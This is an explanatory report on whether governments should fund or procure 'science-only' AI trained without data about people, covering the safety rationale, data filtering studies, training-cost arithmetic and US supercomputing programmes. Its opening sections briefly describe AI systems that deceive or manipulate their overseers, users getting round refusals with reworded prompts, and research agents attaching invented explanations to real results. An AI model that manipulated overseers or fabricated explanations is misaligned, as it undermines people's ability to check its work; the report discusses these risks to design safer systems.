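# Public funding and government procurement of science-only AI

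## What science-only AI is and why it may need public money

A science-only AI system learns from scientific and engineering data and does scientific and engineering work, and its makers leave data about people out of its training as far as they can. A program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence comes close to fitting this description. A chatbot doesn't fit it, because its makers trained it on a vast amount of human-written text, from which it acquired a working knowledge of how people think, argue and react. Most of the AI systems that the public knows by name are general-purpose models like this, usually language models, which serve many tasks, including some in chemistry or physics.

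The proposal comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing harm. Its key term is the "human model", which means whatever inside an AI system lets it predict what people believe, say or do. The human model is rarely a separate part that an engineer could remove. In a language model, it is spread through the same numbers that encode the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry.

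The argument for leaving information about people out of an AI's training is that a system is harder to check if it can predict the people checking it. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, imagine an advanced system that designs a transit network for a city. Its operators test it on invented cities and use the results to decide whether to trust it with the real one. If the system has no model of people, a design that looks good to the operators is fair evidence that the design is good. If it has one, it may have found a design that only looks good, and the operators' inspection is no longer independent of the system. A human model would also help a system hide its activity or manipulate its operators, and it makes programming errors more dangerous, because the worst outcomes depend on information about what people care about. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals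 for building safe advanced AI*, turned this into a proposal called "STEM AI", which is to train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and to use transparency tools (methods for examining a model's internal workings) to check that it considers nothing else. He does not claim that this restriction alone makes a system safe. He thinks the most capable systems of this kind would probably still develop aims at odds with people's, and that a system confined to its subject could build another system that isn't. The hope is that such behaviour is easier to prevent without a human model.

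Kumar and Garrabrant themselves raise the objection that science-only AI might be safe but not very useful, since it is unclear how a machine that proves theorems superbly would lead to a better future. Hubinger adds that one of the main uses for a first advanced AI might be helping to make the second one safe. A system with no human model cannot do that work, and its discoveries might make dangerous AI easier to build. His reply is that some purely scientific problems are worth solving for their own sake. He names protein folding, nanotechnology and cures for major illnesses, whose economic gains "could easily surpass those from any other form of advanced AI". Someone who wants AI for those gains would therefore lose little by giving up its other uses. That seems right, but it leaves the concern about safety research largely unanswered. Hubinger suggests that the gains could fund such research,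 but somebody would have to choose to spend them that way.

### Limits on data and limits on use

A government can confine an AI system to science in two ways. A data restriction limits what a model learns from, and so what it can know, as when a ministry trains a model only on crystal structures. A use restriction limits, by contract, licence or law, what people may do with a model, whatever it knows. For example, a ministry could buy access to a commercial chatbot under a contract that lets only its physicists use it, and only for physics, but the chatbot would still have its model of humans.

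There is decent evidence that data restrictions can work. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to produce language models that were ignorant of medicine but still competent in biology. They used a small classifier to mark the medical words and word fragments (tokens) in a large collection of educational web pages, then trained models that either learned nothing from the marked tokens or never saw them. Their largest filtered models scored near chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. On medical text, the largest model trained with the tokens removed did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with roughly one seven-thousandth of the compute. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, although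 the largest model had 1.8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than a leading commercial system has.

The ignorance also seems to last. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered hazardous material out of the training data for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, then tried to restore the knowledge by training the model further on up to 305 million tokens. The filtered model resisted this better than models given safeguards after training. Teaching a finished model to refuse certain requests is a much weaker protection, since users can get round the refusals with cleverly worded prompts or a little retraining.

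It is less clear that this carries over from medicine to knowledge about people. Medicine has fairly clear boundaries that a classifier can find, but people turn up in nearly everything humans write, including chemistry papers, whose writers are trying to convince a reviewer. Filtering does appear to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). That is a reason to try it, but the same report lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to the remaining data. Even small amounts of leftover data can matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, picked up basic French from scraps of it in English documents, and Kumar and Garrabrant note that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it. This is why the definition of science-only AI says "as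 far as they can". A model may also use its tools to recover what its makers kept out of its training, for instance by searching the web, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

Restricting how a model is used costs a government almost nothing, because somebody else has already built the model. Restricting the data a model is trained on normally requires the government to pay for its own training run. The data restriction is harder to undo, though, because turning a science-only model into a general one takes a great deal of new training, whereas a later minister can quickly amend a contract. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that developers should probably decide early whether a system will model humans at all, which for a government means before it commits the budget.

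### Which systems contain a human model

The AI that scientists use falls roughly into models of physical data, language models for science, and agents that run experiments.

Of existing AI systems, models of physical data come closest to science-only AI. A weather model learns from past records of temperature, pressure and wind. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, learned from structures that laboratories had already worked out. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) describes Evo 2's training data as genomes from all domains of life, excluding viruses. Such a model may well learn from human DNA without learning to model people in the relevant sense, since nothing in a chromosome lets it predict what a person will say.

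Mathematics can also come close to this. A computer can check a formal proof, so a developer can generate problems and verify answers in effectively unlimited numbers without relying on feedback from people, who might be fooled. But the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) observes that the same property makes mathematics attractive for training general-purpose models. A system trained on scientific data is not science-only if it is also trained on many other kinds of data.

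A language model built for science is not necessarily science-only AI, because it may also learn about people. *Intern-S1-Pro* (Intern-S1-Pro Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes a model with a trillion parameters that handles more than a hundred specialised tasks in chemistry, materials, life sciences and earth sciences. Its developers continued its training on six trillion tokens of text and captioned images, and the paper discusses at some length how to blend scientific data with general data such as news and social media. The model therefore learns about humans too, as its developers intend, since they also present it as a strong general system. A project's name is also a poor guide to whether it is science-only. The "Scientist AI" in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) is a safety proposal for a system that learns from statements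 in ordinary language and can predict agents and their actions. If the argument works, the system has no goals of its own, but it is not science-only AI.

Some models are borderline cases. LOGOS, described in *Speaking the Language of Science* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), writes proteins, small molecules, chemical reactions and materials in one shared notation and learns to continue the sequence, much as a chatbot continues a sentence. All 44.87 billion tokens of its added training data are scientific, but its developers started from the weights of a general language model. LOGOS therefore began with whatever that model had learned about people, and it is unclear how much of that remains.

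Agents that run experiments usually have a general-purpose model inside. Coscientist, one of the systems that *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) surveys, connects GPT-4 to literature search, code execution and automated laboratory equipment. It therefore contains GPT-4's human model, whatever its robots are pipetting. A partial exception is A-Lab, an automated laboratory for inorganic materials, which combined robots, databases, recipes mined from published text and machine learning before the current fashion for language-model agents. (Its creators corrected their claims about new materials in January 2026, so it is better evidence that the machinery can work together than that it discovered much.)

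Experiments provide an independent check on an AI's measurements, because flattery cannot change a physical result. But *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can follow a correct protocol, get a real result and attach an explanation to it, and the experiment will not reveal that the explanation is invented. The explanation is the part that people read, and it comes from the component that models people.

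Developers are moving towards mixing scientific and general training. The Intern-S1-Pro team reports that a large enough general model, trained jointly on general and specialised tasks, beats specialised models in several scientific tasks. Li and colleagues, who developed LOGOS, conclude that AI for science should perhaps share a technical base with language models. Both claims come from developers testing their own systems. Li and colleagues' conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because most of what they want to share is architecture, training methods and serving infrastructure, and a model can share all of those without being trained on social media. Still, if general training improves scientific results, a state that insists on a data restriction pays more and gets a weaker model. Ho (2026), writing in *Daedalus*, says that no single model can yet work across the natural sciences,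 and that the obstacle is neither computing power nor data.

### The funding gap

The maker of a very valuable scientific model may not be able to earn much from it. Once a laboratory publishes the shape of a protein or a better way to forecast storms, anyone, including competitors, can use the finding, and the laboratory can't charge them for it. Patents protect some inventions for a limited time, but they don't cover laws of nature. The funding gap is the difference between what a model is worth to society and what its maker can earn from it.

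AI companies earn their money mainly from general-purpose products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, about fourteen times as much as a year earlier, and much of the growth came from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). OpenAI told Bloomberg in late 2024 that most of its revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate* (2025), though that evidence is now dated. Some of these customers are scientists, but they are buying a general-purpose model whose training other customers help to pay for. A company that removed people from its training data would lose most of the products that cover its costs. So private money may well produce plenty of AI that is useful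 to science but hardly any large-scale science-only AI.

How much is society missing when research goes unfunded? Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid tracing individual discoveries and work with the whole economy at once. In its simplest form the reasoning fits on one line. Suppose a country spends a share *s* of its income on research in a given year, that this raises income by a fraction *g* in every later year, and that people discount the future at a rate *r*. The stream of gains is worth *g*/*r* today, so

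benefit per dollar = *g* / (*r* × *s*).

If growth is 1.5%, the discount rate is 5% and research spending is 3% of income, round numbers chosen only for illustration, each dollar spent on research returns ten. Jones and Summers then adjust for factors such as the delay before ideas spread, the capital investment needed to use them, health gains and benefits to other countries. They conclude that even on conservative assumptions the benefits are many times the cost. *Fact of the Week* (2021), from ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, summarizes an earlier version of the study as showing about five dollars of social gain per dollar.

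The five-dollar figure includes whatever the innovating firms manage to keep, so it is not the size of the funding gap. It is also an average over all research, and the simple formula behind it attributes all of the growth to research. The figure supports public spending on research in general, but it does not show whether the next billion dollars would be better spent on one enormous model or on a thousand ordinary laboratories.

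Governments have two ways to fill such a gap. Push funding, such as grants and laboratory budgets, is public money for work whose result nobody knows yet. A ministry might give a national laboratory $50 million to train a model of battery materials, and the money would be gone even if the model turned out badly. Pull funding is public money that a government promises in advance but pays only for a result. The ministry might instead promise $50 million to whoever first predicts battery life to within a stated error, and it would owe nothing if nobody succeeded. Push funding requires officials to pick the developer and leaves taxpayers with the risk of failure. Pull funding shifts that risk to the developer, who must also cover the cost of training before receiving any public money, which matters more for bigger models.

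It is an open question whether public funding, government procurement or a mixture of the two could pay for science-only AI at frontier scale, meaning with training compute comparable to the largest runs known at the time. Whether a state would want to pay for it is a separate question. The United States already has a large public programme of AI for science, the Genesis Mission, but such a programme can use general-purpose models. A government that could afford to build a frontier model that knows only physics, chemistry and mathematics also has military, intelligence and tax agencies, which would all find the model more useful if it knew about people.

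## What a frontier-scale scientific model would cost, and whether it must be that large

Developers measure the scale of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. The largest run known to the research institute Epoch AI took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and produced Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025. A government that wanted a science-only model of that size would have to pay for chips, electricity, staff, data, failed experiments, and the computers that run the finished model. The chips are the easiest of these to price.

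### The price of one training run

Suppose the government rents 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips on which developers train most large models, for 90 days. A chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation performs roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Chips never stay at their peak, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other, so assume that they average 35% of it. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives

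100,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The run uses 216 million GPU-hours, which would cost $540 million to rent at $2.50 per GPU-hour. That seems reasonable because it is a little more than the cost of Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at $490 million for 246 million hours on the older H100 chip. Epoch reaches that cost both from rental prices and from the chips' depreciation plus electricity. It warns that its estimate relies on public statements by xAI that are often vague.

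The 35% is somewhat optimistic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume between 15% and 35% for the main phase of training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. At 15%, the same rent buys only 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch's two figures for Grok 4 imply that its chips averaged about 57% of their peak for 16-bit arithmetic, which would take the example past 10²⁷ FLOP, but this is weak evidence because Epoch's count of hours is an estimate. Chip speed is less of a worry, because developers can train with less precise numbers, for which Denain and Wu raise the peak speed by about half, and Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are already on sale.

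The weakest assumption is the price of renting chips. One-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), and prices for newer chips rose faster. Tunguz (2026) reports that the price of a Blackwell B200 on one marketplace rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in about six weeks that spring. By November, the B200's median list price in Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) was $7.99 for customers who rent by the hour without commitment. Earlier in the year, the price was $3.68 in an index from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which gives more weight to the largest cloud companies.

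| Price per GPU-hour | Basis | Rent for the example run |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | Starting assumption | $540 million |
| $3.68 | SemiAnalysis index, B200 | $795 million |
| $5.02 | Sarı's median for reserved B300s, a later Blackwell chip | $1.08 billion |
| $7.99 | Sarı's median for B200s without commitment | $1.73 billion |

A government would negotiate better terms than those in the bottom row, but it would struggle to rent 100,000 chips for only 90 days. SemiAnalysis reports that AI companies rent large clusters on four- or five-year contracts, typically for 24,000 to 48,000 chips or more at a time. A four-year contract for 100,000 chips at $2.50 per chip-hour comes to about $8.8 billion. The state could use the chips for other work after the run, so most of that isn't the cost of one model, but a parliament would have to commit all of it at the start.

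### Staff, experiments and the years afterwards

Electricity adds little to the cost. Epoch estimates Grok 4's consumption at 310 gigawatt-hours, which comes to between $25 million and $62 million at Epoch's assumed price of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. A rental price already includes electricity.

Work before the final run adds much more to the cost, because developers test ideas at smaller scale, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research computing with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. At those ratios, a $540 million run would imply a research computing budget of between $2.4 billion and $5.6 billion.

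That range is probably too high for a government building one model, because the companies' totals also cover other products, including MiniMax's video generator. A latecomer may also save money by learning from the leaders. MiniMax's higher ratio fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies. A science-only project would have less to learn from the leaders, whose experience is mostly with human text.

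*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts research staff at 29% to 49% of total development cost when company shares count as pay, and 19% to 33% when they don't. A national laboratory has no shares to offer, so it must either pay more in cash or hire people who will accept less. In the second case, staff add between a quarter and a half to the computing bill. Development then costs very roughly $3 billion to $8 billion at $2.50 per GPU-hour, excluding new data.

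Running the finished model would add to the cost. For illustration, keeping 10,000 chips for scientists' queries would cost a government $219 million a year at the same price. A government that offered the model free to universities would have to pay this itself, whereas a commercial developer recovers it from customers.

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace held after Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 would use around 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about six times the example. This is an extrapolation, as Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in July 2026. At the same pace, the compute needed to match the frontier could grow 25-fold while a programme spent two years getting its budget approved.

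### Public budgets and private spending

The US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research outside medicine, spends roughly $9 billion a year. It could find $540 million with some difficulty. A programme of $3 billion to $8 billion would take between a third and nearly all of one year's budget. Even spread over five years, it would displace many ordinary grants.

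These sums are modest for the AI industry. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the three months to late October 2026, or about $540 million every 11 hours. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the public share of the computing power in AI supercomputers fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, while the companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%. Machines with mixed ownership make up the rest. The true shift may be larger, since companies publish less about their machines than public owners do. The shares are based on who owns a machine, not who uses it, so computing power that a university rents from a cloud company isn't counted as public. Solstice, a planned public machine, would have 100,000 Blackwell chips, the same number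 as in the example, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure*.

A rich state could therefore pay for a frontier-scale training run. How much science it would get for the money depends on whether scientific models need to be so large.

### Why scientific models are small

Models that learn only from scientific data are hundreds of times smaller than Grok 4. Developers often estimate training compute with a simple rule, which *ProtModernBERT* (2026) applies to protein models:

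FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

In biology, a token is usually a single amino acid or DNA letter. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Evo 2, the genome model, has up to 40 billion parameters, and Nvidia, which helped to develop it, puts its training data at 8.85 trillion DNA letters. By this rule, training it took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 0.5% of Grok 4's total. The estimate is rough because the rule assumes a standard design, which Evo 2 departs from, and because Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* counts 9.3 trillion letters.

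Protein models take even less computation to train. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimates about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the 100-billion-parameter xTrimoPGLM, and ESM3, a protein model from 2024, used about 10²⁴, according to its developers. Specialised programs such as AlphaFold use about a tenth as much as the largest protein language models, according to Epoch AI. Weather models need less still. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, its 2023 forecasting model, on 32 chips for about four weeks, which is at most 2 × 10²² FLOP even if the chips ran continuously.

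The compute gap between protein models and frontier language models is also widening. Epoch finds that compute has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021 for the largest protein language models and about 2.2-fold a year since 2022 for specialised protein models, compared with fivefold a year for frontier language models. These estimates have wide uncertainty. Compute for both kinds of protein model grew faster before those dates.

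The main reason is that measured data run out. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) compares ESM3's 771 billion training tokens with the 15 trillion used for Llama 3, a language model from Meta. The raw count also overstates the variety, because many protein sequences are near-copies from related species, and a few well-studied branches of life supply much of the total. Biologists have collected only what their instruments can measure and what somebody chose to study. ESMC, the 2026 successor to ESM3, was trained on about 2.8 billion sequences, according to Biohub (2026), the non-profit research organisation that released it. ESM3 had about as many. Weather forecasters also have limited data, because there is only one atmosphere to record.

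Under this rule, a frontier-scale run would be a poor match for such data. To use 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a single pass through Evo 2's 9.3 trillion letters, a developer would need a model with about 12 trillion parameters. That model would have more parameters than letters to learn from, and could memorise much of what it saw. A smaller model could instead go over the same letters hundreds of times, but it would learn less from each additional pass.

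Researchers disagree about how close protein models are to this limit. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that protein models still look undertrained even after training far longer than a language model of the same size would need, and that making them bigger should help substantially. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (Serrano, Ciudad and Molina, 2024) found diminishing returns. Its 35-million-parameter model, trained on a reduced data set, predicted sequences about as well as models with 15 billion and 100 billion parameters. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) tested models trained on yearly snapshots of a large protein database from 2011 to 2024 and found no sign of saturation, though more data did not always help.

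Part of the disagreement comes from what people measure. *ProGen2* (2022) found that larger models were better at capturing the natural protein sequences in the training data. But accuracy at predicting how well an altered protein would work, which is closer to what a biologist wants, peaked at 764 million parameters and then declined. The larger models did seem to do better on proteins far from any natural one. Bigger protein models will probably keep getting better at capturing their training data, but that is a poor guide to whether they will be more useful, so a ministry should ask for evidence of usefulness before it pays for a larger one.

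Mathematics is the clearest exception, since developers can generate its data themselves. Simulation is a partial exception. Chemists can calculate the properties of a molecule that nobody has made, but each calculation takes computer time, and a model trained on the results learns the simulation's approximations along with the chemistry.

### What the data cost

In sciences that depend on measurement, the data can cost far more than the chips. Cai and colleagues note that the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures used to train AlphaFold, grew from 7 structures in 1971 to more than 250,000 today. By a common rule of thumb, redoing one structure costs about $100,000 on average. Replacing the archive would then cost about $25 billion, or 46 times the rent for the example run.

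AlphaFold's developers paid almost none of the $25 billion, because public agencies and charities had already paid most of it over five decades, for reasons unrelated to AI. Data for the next model need not cost that much, because laboratories can now solve many structures for less than the average cost, and many entries show the same protein with different molecules attached. For comparison, $540 million would buy about 5,400 new structures at $100,000 each, enlarging the archive by 2%.

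Two percent more of the same data would achieve little, so the choice of what to measure matters a great deal. Spinner and colleagues describe biological data as redundant, noisy and sparse, and call for targeted collection, in which researchers measure what existing data cover badly. These measurements are also a natural thing for a state to buy, since they have the same funding gap as models.

### Where narrow and general-purpose models lead

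Narrow models still lead where the task starts from physical measurements. Cai and colleagues point out that an agent built on a language model cannot predict the structure of an uncharacterised protein without AlphaFold or a similar tool. Narrow models are also still improving. Biohub's researchers used ESMFold2, a structure model built on ESMC, to design proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, 36% to 88% of the compact designs worked, depending on the target, as did 15% to 29% of the antibody-based designs. These are the developers' own results, but a laboratory assay is a harder test than a benchmark.

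Adding this ability to a general-purpose model has proved awkward. *Calpha* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained the language model Qwen to fold proteins by passing its internal signals to a separate structure module that had already learned the task. After this training, Qwen's accuracy on 350 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 77.4% to 70.3%. This was a small test of an early version, and the Intern-S1-Pro team claims that joint training helped its far larger model, which suggests that size may reduce the problem. Even so, Calpha relies on a narrow model to produce the structure.

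In mathematics, general-purpose models have overtaken narrow ones. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, both built for proofs, together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. A year later, an advanced version of Gemini, the company's general-purpose model, scored 35 and reached the gold standard with proofs in ordinary language. General-purpose models have since moved on to research problems. This is a problem for science-only AI, because mathematics is both the field where it could most easily grow to frontier scale and the one where its general-purpose competitors are strongest.

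General-purpose models also lead in language-based work, such as reading papers, writing analysis code and planning a series of steps. Biomni, an agent for biologists, uses a language model that calls narrow models as tools. Cai and colleagues caution that the recognised successes of such agents are mostly in conventional data analysis, and that the agents have proved brittle in independent tests on realistic tasks.

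### The case for buying general-purpose models

A science minister could reasonably conclude that the state should buy access to general-purpose models and let companies build them. Commercial customers already pay to train these models on a scale that no science budget can match. The models are also better at mathematics, and they can call on narrow models for proteins or weather. The state could pay for those narrow models itself, because the computing is cheap. By the arithmetic above, a final run the size of Evo 2's would take about 670,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $1.7 million at $2.50 an hour and less than $6 million even at the November list price. A frontier-scale science-only model would cost billions, and outside mathematics it might run out of data long before it used all its compute.

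Supporters of science-only AI can accept nearly all of this and still object to the conclusion. A purchase contract would leave the human model in place, so a government that cares about the safety argument cannot buy what it wants from existing suppliers. The low cost of narrow models also supports their case, because if most sciences don't need frontier scale, a state can have science-only AI in those fields now and spend most of its money on data and staff.

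No collection of narrow protein, weather and materials models will read the literature, form a hypothesis across several fields and plan the experiment. If scientists use a general-purpose model for that, the most capable system in the laboratory still has a model of humans, and keeping information about people out of the other models adds little safety. Avoiding this would require a system that reasons broadly about science without learning from ordinary human writing. Nobody has shown that this is possible at any scale, so a government that funded the $540 million run would be paying largely to find out whether it is. Mathematics is the most sensible place to try, because its data don't run out.

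## US supercomputing programmes before AI, from weapons simulation to exascale

The US government has twice paid for computers far beyond anything on sale at the time, first to simulate nuclear weapons and later for science and weapons together. Nearly all of the money went to simulation, in which a computer calculates from physical laws how something will behave, and very little went to AI. But the officials in charge faced much the same problem as a government that wanted a frontier-scale science-only model, because they needed something very large and expensive that no company would build for its ordinary customers.

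### Simulation instead of nuclear tests

The United States used to check its nuclear weapons by exploding some of them, and it carried out more than 1,000 tests before Congress imposed a moratorium in September 1992. Three years later, the government decided to pursue a treaty banning all tests, however small. Existing weapons would therefore stay in service well past their planned lives, without test explosions to show whether ageing parts still worked. The Department of Energy, which runs the weapons laboratories, responded with the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), a programme to simulate nuclear explosions in three dimensions. The fullest account of its early years is *Nuclear Weapons* (1999), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

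Some two-dimensional weapons simulations had taken up to 500 hours on the Cray YMP, a supercomputer from the period when the laboratories designed some of these weapons. Moving to three dimensions makes a calculation 1,000 times larger, and more detailed physics could make it another 100,000 times larger. From estimates like these, the Department concluded that it needed 100 trillion operations a second to finish its largest calculations within several days. It wanted that speed by 2004, while designers who remembered real tests could still judge whether the simulations were right. More than 60% of the designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, two of the three weapons laboratories, were already between 50 and 65.

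The Department spread the risk across competing vendors. Intel built a machine for Sandia, the third laboratory, while Silicon Graphics supplied Los Alamos and IBM supplied Livermore. The Silicon Graphics and IBM machines used different technologies, so a flaw in one design would not stop the whole programme. The Department also chose to build on technology that vendors could sell to other customers.

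The contracts specified acceptance tests, which a new machine has to pass before the buyer treats it as finished. The Los Alamos machine was unreliable and did not pass all of them on time. Meanwhile, the Department announced that it had set a world speed record. GAO found that the record came from a much easier test than the one in the contract, and that the contract's test would have halved the reported speed. A government that buys a scientific model could get similarly inflated results if it lets the developer choose the benchmark.

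In 1995, the Department expected to spend $1.7 billion on the programme between 1996 and 2001. By 1999, its estimate for the same years had risen to $2.9 billion, with a total of $5.2 billion up to 2004. Much of the increase came from the test ban, which raised the required increase in computing power from 1,000-fold to 100,000-fold. Some of it came from poor forecasting. The Department had planned for the three laboratories to share one machine capable of 3 trillion operations a second, but the network for sharing it wasn't ready, so the Department bought two, for almost $220 million.

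Computers accounted for only $776 million of the $5.2 billion, or about 15%, while software and supporting technology took $3.9 billion. AI companies divide their computing budgets in a similar way, with the final training run as the smaller part. ASCI spent so much on software partly because the market for it was small. Vendors were developing some of the specialised tools that ASCI's programmers needed, but they did only limited work on them because few other customers wanted them, so the Department paid universities to work on the same problem.

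GAO's main complaint was that nobody could tell whether the programme was on schedule. One "critical" milestone, on the ageing of weapon materials, was due in 1997. Los Alamos officials did not know about it and thought it was Sandia's responsibility. Sandia officials said they had met it but couldn't say exactly what it had required.

### The Exascale Computing Project

A 2015 presidential order told federal agencies to speed up the delivery of an exascale computer, which performs at least a billion billion (10¹⁸) operations a second. GAO's *High-Performance Computing* (2021) reports that the resulting plan forecast that practical exascale machines would reach the market only in the mid- to late 2020s, and aimed to have one by the middle of the decade. The government was therefore paying mainly to get the machines earlier and to have them suit its own work.

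The Department of Energy's Exascale Computing Project paid for software and vendors' research. It lasted seven years and cost $1.8 billion, according to the project's *Foundations to National Progress*. That sum excludes the computers, which the laboratories bought under separate contracts.

ECP defined its milestones, whether or not it had ASCI in mind. Eleven scientific programs each had to do 50 times as much useful work per second by the end of the project as at the start. For WarpX, which simulates particle accelerators, the measure was the number of particles and grid cells updated each second. Another 14 programs each had to solve a stated problem that needed an exascale machine. ECP would meet its formal goal if half of each group succeeded. Outside experts reviewed each result before a federal official signed off on it.

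**Shared research costs.** In June 2017, the Department of Energy awarded $258 million over three years to AMD, Cray, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), IBM, Intel and Nvidia under a programme called PathForward (Department of Energy, 2017). Each company had to cover at least 40% of the cost of its project, which brought the total to at least $430 million. The money paid for research on memory, networks, reliability and energy use. It didn't commit the Department to buying anything, which in effect let it fund several designs and choose among them later. None of the three exascale machines uses IBM or Nvidia chips, but two use AMD's, and all three use the network that PathForward helped Cray to develop.

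The research also addressed the obstacle of power consumption. According to GAO, planners once expected an exascale computer to need its own power plant. Frontier, the first of the three, uses less than 30 megawatts, according to the Exascale Computing Project (2024).

Chip designers and scientists developed hardware and software together. Allen, Anchell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aurora* that Intel designed the GPU for the Aurora machine around the project's scientific needs from the outset. The GPU performs 64-bit arithmetic, which many simulations need, as fast as 32-bit arithmetic, and has separate units for the less precise arithmetic used in AI. The Exascale Computing Project (ECP) also set up six centres to write software components that many programs could share. WarpX's developers used one of these components and got their code running on four of the world's fastest computers,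 which had chips from different makers.

**Purchase and acceptance.** The table lists the contract values that the Department and the vendors announced in 2019 and the delivery dates that the Department reported to GAO in 2021.

| Machine and laboratory | Main suppliers | Announced value | Planned delivery | First measured at exascale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | HPE and AMD | Over $600 million | 2021 | May 2022 |
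| Aurora, Argonne | Intel and HPE | Over $500 million | 2022 | May 2024 |
| El Capitan, Livermore | HPE and AMD | About $600 million | 2023 | November 2024 |

The last two columns measure different things, because a machine needs months of repairs and acceptance testing after its cabinets arrive. Even so, Aurora was clearly late. *DOE Exascale Computing Project* (Diachin, 2024), the project's final report to its advisory committee, records that engineers finished installing Aurora in June 2023 and that ECP's teams got access to the whole machine only that November. In May 2024 Aurora had just passed exascale, using 87% of its hardware. Frontier had been open to all of ECP's teams since April 2023, and all 16 of the programs from the Department's science offices that had met their targets did so on Frontier. Buying several machines from different suppliers protected the project, as it had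 at ASCI.

The contracts and ECP together come to roughly $3.5 billion, excluding operating costs. That is near the low end of what one frontier-scale model might cost to develop, which is $3 billion to $8 billion at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

### How well the exascale project did

Ten of the 11 programs reached the 50-fold target, according to *Exascale Computing Project*, a retrospective by the project's former director (Kothe, 2025). Twelve of the other 14 solved their stated problems, and the vendors met all 267 of their research milestones. Diachin gives speed-ups for nine of the programs, ranging from 70-fold to 3,467-fold, with a median of 334-fold. She also says that the project finished on time and under budget, but as its director she was not a neutral judge, and her claim doesn't cover the machines.

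The 50-fold target was less demanding than it sounds. It counted gains from hardware and from better methods together (Heroux, 2023, *ECP Update and Future Sustainability*). The Department had said in 2017 that an exascale machine would be at least 50 times faster than the country's best computer at the time, so a program could come close to the target just by making full use of the new hardware. Most of the nine did far better, which suggests that the software improved a great deal too. The starting points differed, though. WarpX's 500-fold gain is relative to a run on Edison (Kothe, Diachin and Hart, 2022, *ECP Update*), which was less powerful than the country's best computer.

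Most scientists will probably see smaller gains. *Experiences Readying Applications for Exascale* (2023) points out that the teams behind such results were already skilled at programming GPUs and had early access to hardware and dedicated expert help.

ECP's strict management also had drawbacks. *Scalable Delivery of Scalable Libraries and Tools* (2023) describes how the Department funded ECP as a construction project, with a system that compared the progress of 35 software teams with the plan. Kothe guesses that unnecessary parts of this process added about 10% to the cost and schedule. He says that the leaders did little but prepare in the two or three months before each major review. He also thinks that Congress and the White House budget office like projects with measurable results, so the paperwork may have helped ECP keep its funding.

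### How much of this applies to AI

The exascale project shows that a government can write a demanding specification, share the risk with companies and get what it asked for, a year or two late. Each of these steps worked under conditions that might not hold for a science-only model.

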